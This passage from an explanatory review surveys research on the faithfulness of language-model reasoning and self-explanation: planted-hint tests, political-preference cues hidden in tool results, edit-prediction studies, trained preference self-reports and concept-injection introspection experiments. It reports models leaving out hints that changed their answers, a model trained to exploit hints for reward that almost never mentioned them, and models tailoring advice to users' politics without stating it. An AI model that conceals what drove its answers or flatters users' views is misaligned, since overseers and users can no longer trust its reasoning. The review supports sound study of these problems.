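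*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) looked for a similar problem by comparing the reasoning a model wrote when two versions of a prompt led it to opposite answers. The reasoning in these pairs was still 96% as similar as in pairs that led to the same answer. Only GPT-4o's reasoning changed significantly along with its answer. In the examples the researchers read, it cited definite facts under one version and wrote under the other that it lacked specific knowledge. However, high similarity doesn't prove that the reasoning was irrelevant, because two texts about the same person will share most of their words even if they reach opposite conclusions.

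### Planting a hint

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation includes what produced the answer, and the most common test of it uses a planted hint. A researcher asks a model for the capital of Australia, and it answers Canberra. She asks again in a new conversation, but adds that a professor thinks the answer is Sydney. If the model now answers Sydney, the hint is the likely cause, because nothing else in the prompt has changed. She then checks whether the model's reasoning includes the professor's opinion or only the fact that Sydney is the largest city. If the hint changes 50 answers and appears in the reasoning for 20 of them, the acknowledgment rate is 40%.

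This resembles the studies in which the right-hand position of stockings or a list of word pairs influenced people's answers, but they didn't mention it. Here, though, the researcher can see how the same model answers with and without the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023, using cues such as answers suggested by a supposed expert and worked examples in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern. Young reports that these cues systematically influenced models' answers without appearing in the chain of thought.

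In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint to test reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. According to Young, when a hint had influenced their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The reasoning that omitted hints was longer than the reasoning that mentioned them, so the models weren't leaving them out to save space. After further training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

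Young then used the same six kinds of hint on 12 publicly released models that anyone can run. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, and the hints changed their answers in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which a model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method predicted this share better than its size did.

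DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged about 75% of the hints in this study, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found for the same model. Part of the difference may come from how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young had earlier applied three ways of counting to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints in which a user suggests an answer, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance. We therefore can't learn much about a model from a single percentage unless we know how the researchers counted.

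A simple keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who reads only the final answer will usually see no sign of the hint. Young takes the gap to suggest that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. But final answers are usually much shorter than the reasoning and leave most of it out. A keyword can also appear in the reasoning without any statement that the hint mattered.

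How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the type of hint. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model may be more likely to mention a hint that looks suspicious than one that helps it solve the problem.

These tests check whether an explanation mentions one cause, chosen by the researcher, so a model with a low rate may still describe the rest of its reasoning accurately. A high rate can also be misleading. A model that mentioned every hint it was given, including those that had no effect on its answer, would get a perfect score even if it couldn't identify the ones that did.

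### Cues in emails and browsing histories

Models increasingly work as agents that search the web or read a user's files, where they may pick up cues that most people wouldn't call hints. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 models, including recent ones like DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. In one scenario, the model had to advise on a county board's vote about resettling Afghan refugees, and the prompt contained evidence of the user's politics.

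The researchers varied where the evidence of the user's views appeared, either in the user's message or in the results of a tool. They also varied its form, either a plain summary of those views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them. Their standard was stricter than in earlier hint tests, because the reasoning had to state an intention to tailor the answer to the user's politics, not just mention them.

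Among answers that matched the user's preference, every model stated this intention less often when the evidence of that preference came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B, although the text was identical in both places. Every model also stated it less often when it had to infer the preference from raw material. Models could generally understand the evidence, since in a separate test of 11 of them, each identified the right preference more than 80% of the time.

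Gema and colleagues also calculated how often an answer followed the preference without the reasoning stating the intention to do so. If half of the answers follow the preference and the reasoning states the intention in 60% of those, the result is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6), or 20% of all answers. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap in this measure between tools and user messages by at most 7 points. Telling them to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap in seven models. But for Qwen 3.5, the gap narrowed mostly because unstated tailoring became more common with user messages, rather than less common with tools.

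Some of these answers may have matched the user's preference by coincidence. Each scenario had one version for each side of an issue, so a model that ignored the evidence and always took the same side would still match about half the time. Across all the models, between 43% and 58% of answers followed the preference, depending on the condition. To reduce coincidental matches, the researchers left out cases in which the model took a firm position without any evidence of the user's views. Even so, if models are more likely to ignore evidence from tools, more of the matches with that evidence will be coincidences. A model that ignored the evidence has no tailoring to disclose, so these coincidences would make the gap look larger than it is.

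The rates also depend on which model judges the reasoning. Gema and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5. A second judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, found more stated intentions in every model but confirmed the main pattern.

### Predicting what would change an answer

When researchers plant a cue in a prompt, they know which cause to look for, but most of what a model does has causes that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) look for these causes by editing prompts that people have sent to chatbots.

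A user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by its first number, rounds down and adds the second number. With 10 and 2, it can therefore return any whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts, claiming that the highest value was 9. When the researchers renamed "max" and "min" as "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently misled it.

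The explanation "I was misled by the names" is useful because it predicts that changing the names will remove the error. Karvonen and colleagues built an automated system that found thousands of unexpected behaviours like this one and tested possible causes of each. They then turned the results into yes-or-no questions about whether a particular edit would change the model's behaviour. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if it changed it by 15 points or less.

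They first gave these questions to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, which could read the conversation. Some copies could also use one of three tools that describe Gemma's internal activity in words or as lists of features. None of the tools improved the predictions. The descriptions nearly always included both the detail in question and the behaviour, but hardly ever a causal link between them. Information from inside a model doesn't by itself explain an answer, which is also why the addition study needed experiments that altered the features.

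Karvonen and colleagues then trained models to answer such questions about themselves. The models improved on behaviours that weren't in the training, on prompts from a different source and on an existing hint test. This is encouraging because skill at hint tests may not carry over to ordinary questions. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method by Hase and Potts that raised performance by 35 points with planted hints, but by only 2 points in a more general test.

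Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words had weaker and more mixed results. It is easier to answer a yes-or-no question about the names "max" and "min" than to think of the names as a possible cause. Morris's participants also had an easier task because the researchers listed the attributes for them. A model may also learn what influences language models in general, which an observer could learn too. Karvonen and colleagues do not claim that the models introspect.

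### Reporting preferences learned in training

Hint tests mostly measure what a model mentions without being asked. Plunkett and colleagues asked models directly how much weight they had given each factor, much as Morris and colleagues had asked people. Plunkett's team first gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini preferences that the models couldn't have learned from human writing.

The researchers invented 100 characters and gave each one a single type of choice, such as Macbeth choosing between condos. Each character had five weights, drawn at random from −100 to 100. A weight of −60 on ceiling height, for example, would mean that Macbeth preferred low ceilings. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character without showing the models the weights. The models then made new choices for the characters, and the weights implied by those choices correlated with the original weights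 at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini.

In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine choosing as Macbeth and to say how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The models couldn't infer the weights from their own choices, because these conversations contained none. Common sense wouldn't help much either, since the weights were random and as likely to favour low ceilings as high ones. To check this, the researchers put the same questions to the original models, which hadn't been trained on the characters' choices.

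The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. Finally, they used new characters with no invented weights, so the models had to rely on their existing ideas of what such a character would want. One example was Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal.

| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
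|---|---|---|
| Original model, guessing the trained model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained on the characters' choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Also trained on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The difference between the first two rows is good evidence that the models' reports contained information about their own preferences. The third row shows that training can improve the reports, even for characters whose weights the models were never given in writing.

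The results for new characters are harder to interpret because the preferences were no longer random, so the models could use common sense for both the choices and the reports. The training may have taught the models to turn sensible guesses about a character into numbers, and there was no outside observer to show how accurate such guesses would be.

Plunkett and colleagues compare the trained models' accuracy with the average correlation of about 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes. But the human figure averages one correlation per person, while the figures for models combine the attributes of all the characters. When Morris and colleagues pooled the weights from different people in this way, the relationship was weaker, at 0.65. The people also had no practice with correct reports.

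Accurate reports don't prove that a model examines its own processing. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that learning to choose low ceilings may also have taught the models to describe Macbeth as someone who likes low ceilings. The description would then be true even if the model hadn't examined how it makes the choice. This wouldn't matter much to a user who only wants to know what the model favours, but the description might not change if something new, like a hint in the prompt, affected one particular choice.

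### Looking for privileged access

In 2024, Binder and colleagues tested for privileged access by training models to predict how they would respond to a prompt without responding to it. Plunkett and colleagues report that each model predicted its own responses better than other models could.

However, a model might do this by working out its response internally and then describing it. If it were asked whether its answer to a question about Australia's capital would start with a vowel, it could settle on "Canberra" and check the first letter. This would use information that an observer lacks, but it wouldn't show any knowledge of why the model would answer "Canberra".

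*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* looked for a similar advantage in models without special training and didn't find one. It asked models to judge sentences and compared their judgments with the probabilities they assigned to those sentences. A model's judgments predicted its own probabilities no better than a very similar model's judgments did. In the temperature experiment by Song and colleagues, models also judged their own settings no better than other models did. Together, these results suggest that privileged access doesn't appear in every task. They don't contradict Binder's result, because the tasks were different and Binder's models had practised predicting themselves.

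In experiments at Anthropic in 2025, Lindsey tested whether the model could detect a change to its own internal activity. He recorded the activity that went with a concept, such as bread, and added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He told the model that he might insert a thought and asked whether it noticed one. To succeed, the model had to say that it did and name the concept.

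Even with the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 identified the inserted concept only about 20% of the time. Lucky guesses can't explain these successes, because there were many possible concepts and the model almost never claimed to notice a thought when none had been inserted.

Later studies disagree about what the successes mean. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* interprets them less sceptically than Singh and colleagues do. Either way, noticing an inserted thought is very different from explaining an answer. The inserted activity may stand out because it is unrelated to the conversation, whereas the features that added 36 and 59 were part of Claude's normal processing. To explain correctly how it got 95, Claude would have had to report which of its many ordinary features had produced that answer.

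In another experiment, closer to ordinary explanations, Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word into a model's answer and then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. The model usually said the word was an accident. But when he also inserted the word's concept into the model's internal activity from before the word appeared, the model more often said it had meant the word and gave a reason. It seems to have used that earlier activity to judge whether it had meant to say the word. The reason it gave was still false, like those of people in the choice-blindness experiments who explained why they had picked a photograph they had actually rejected.
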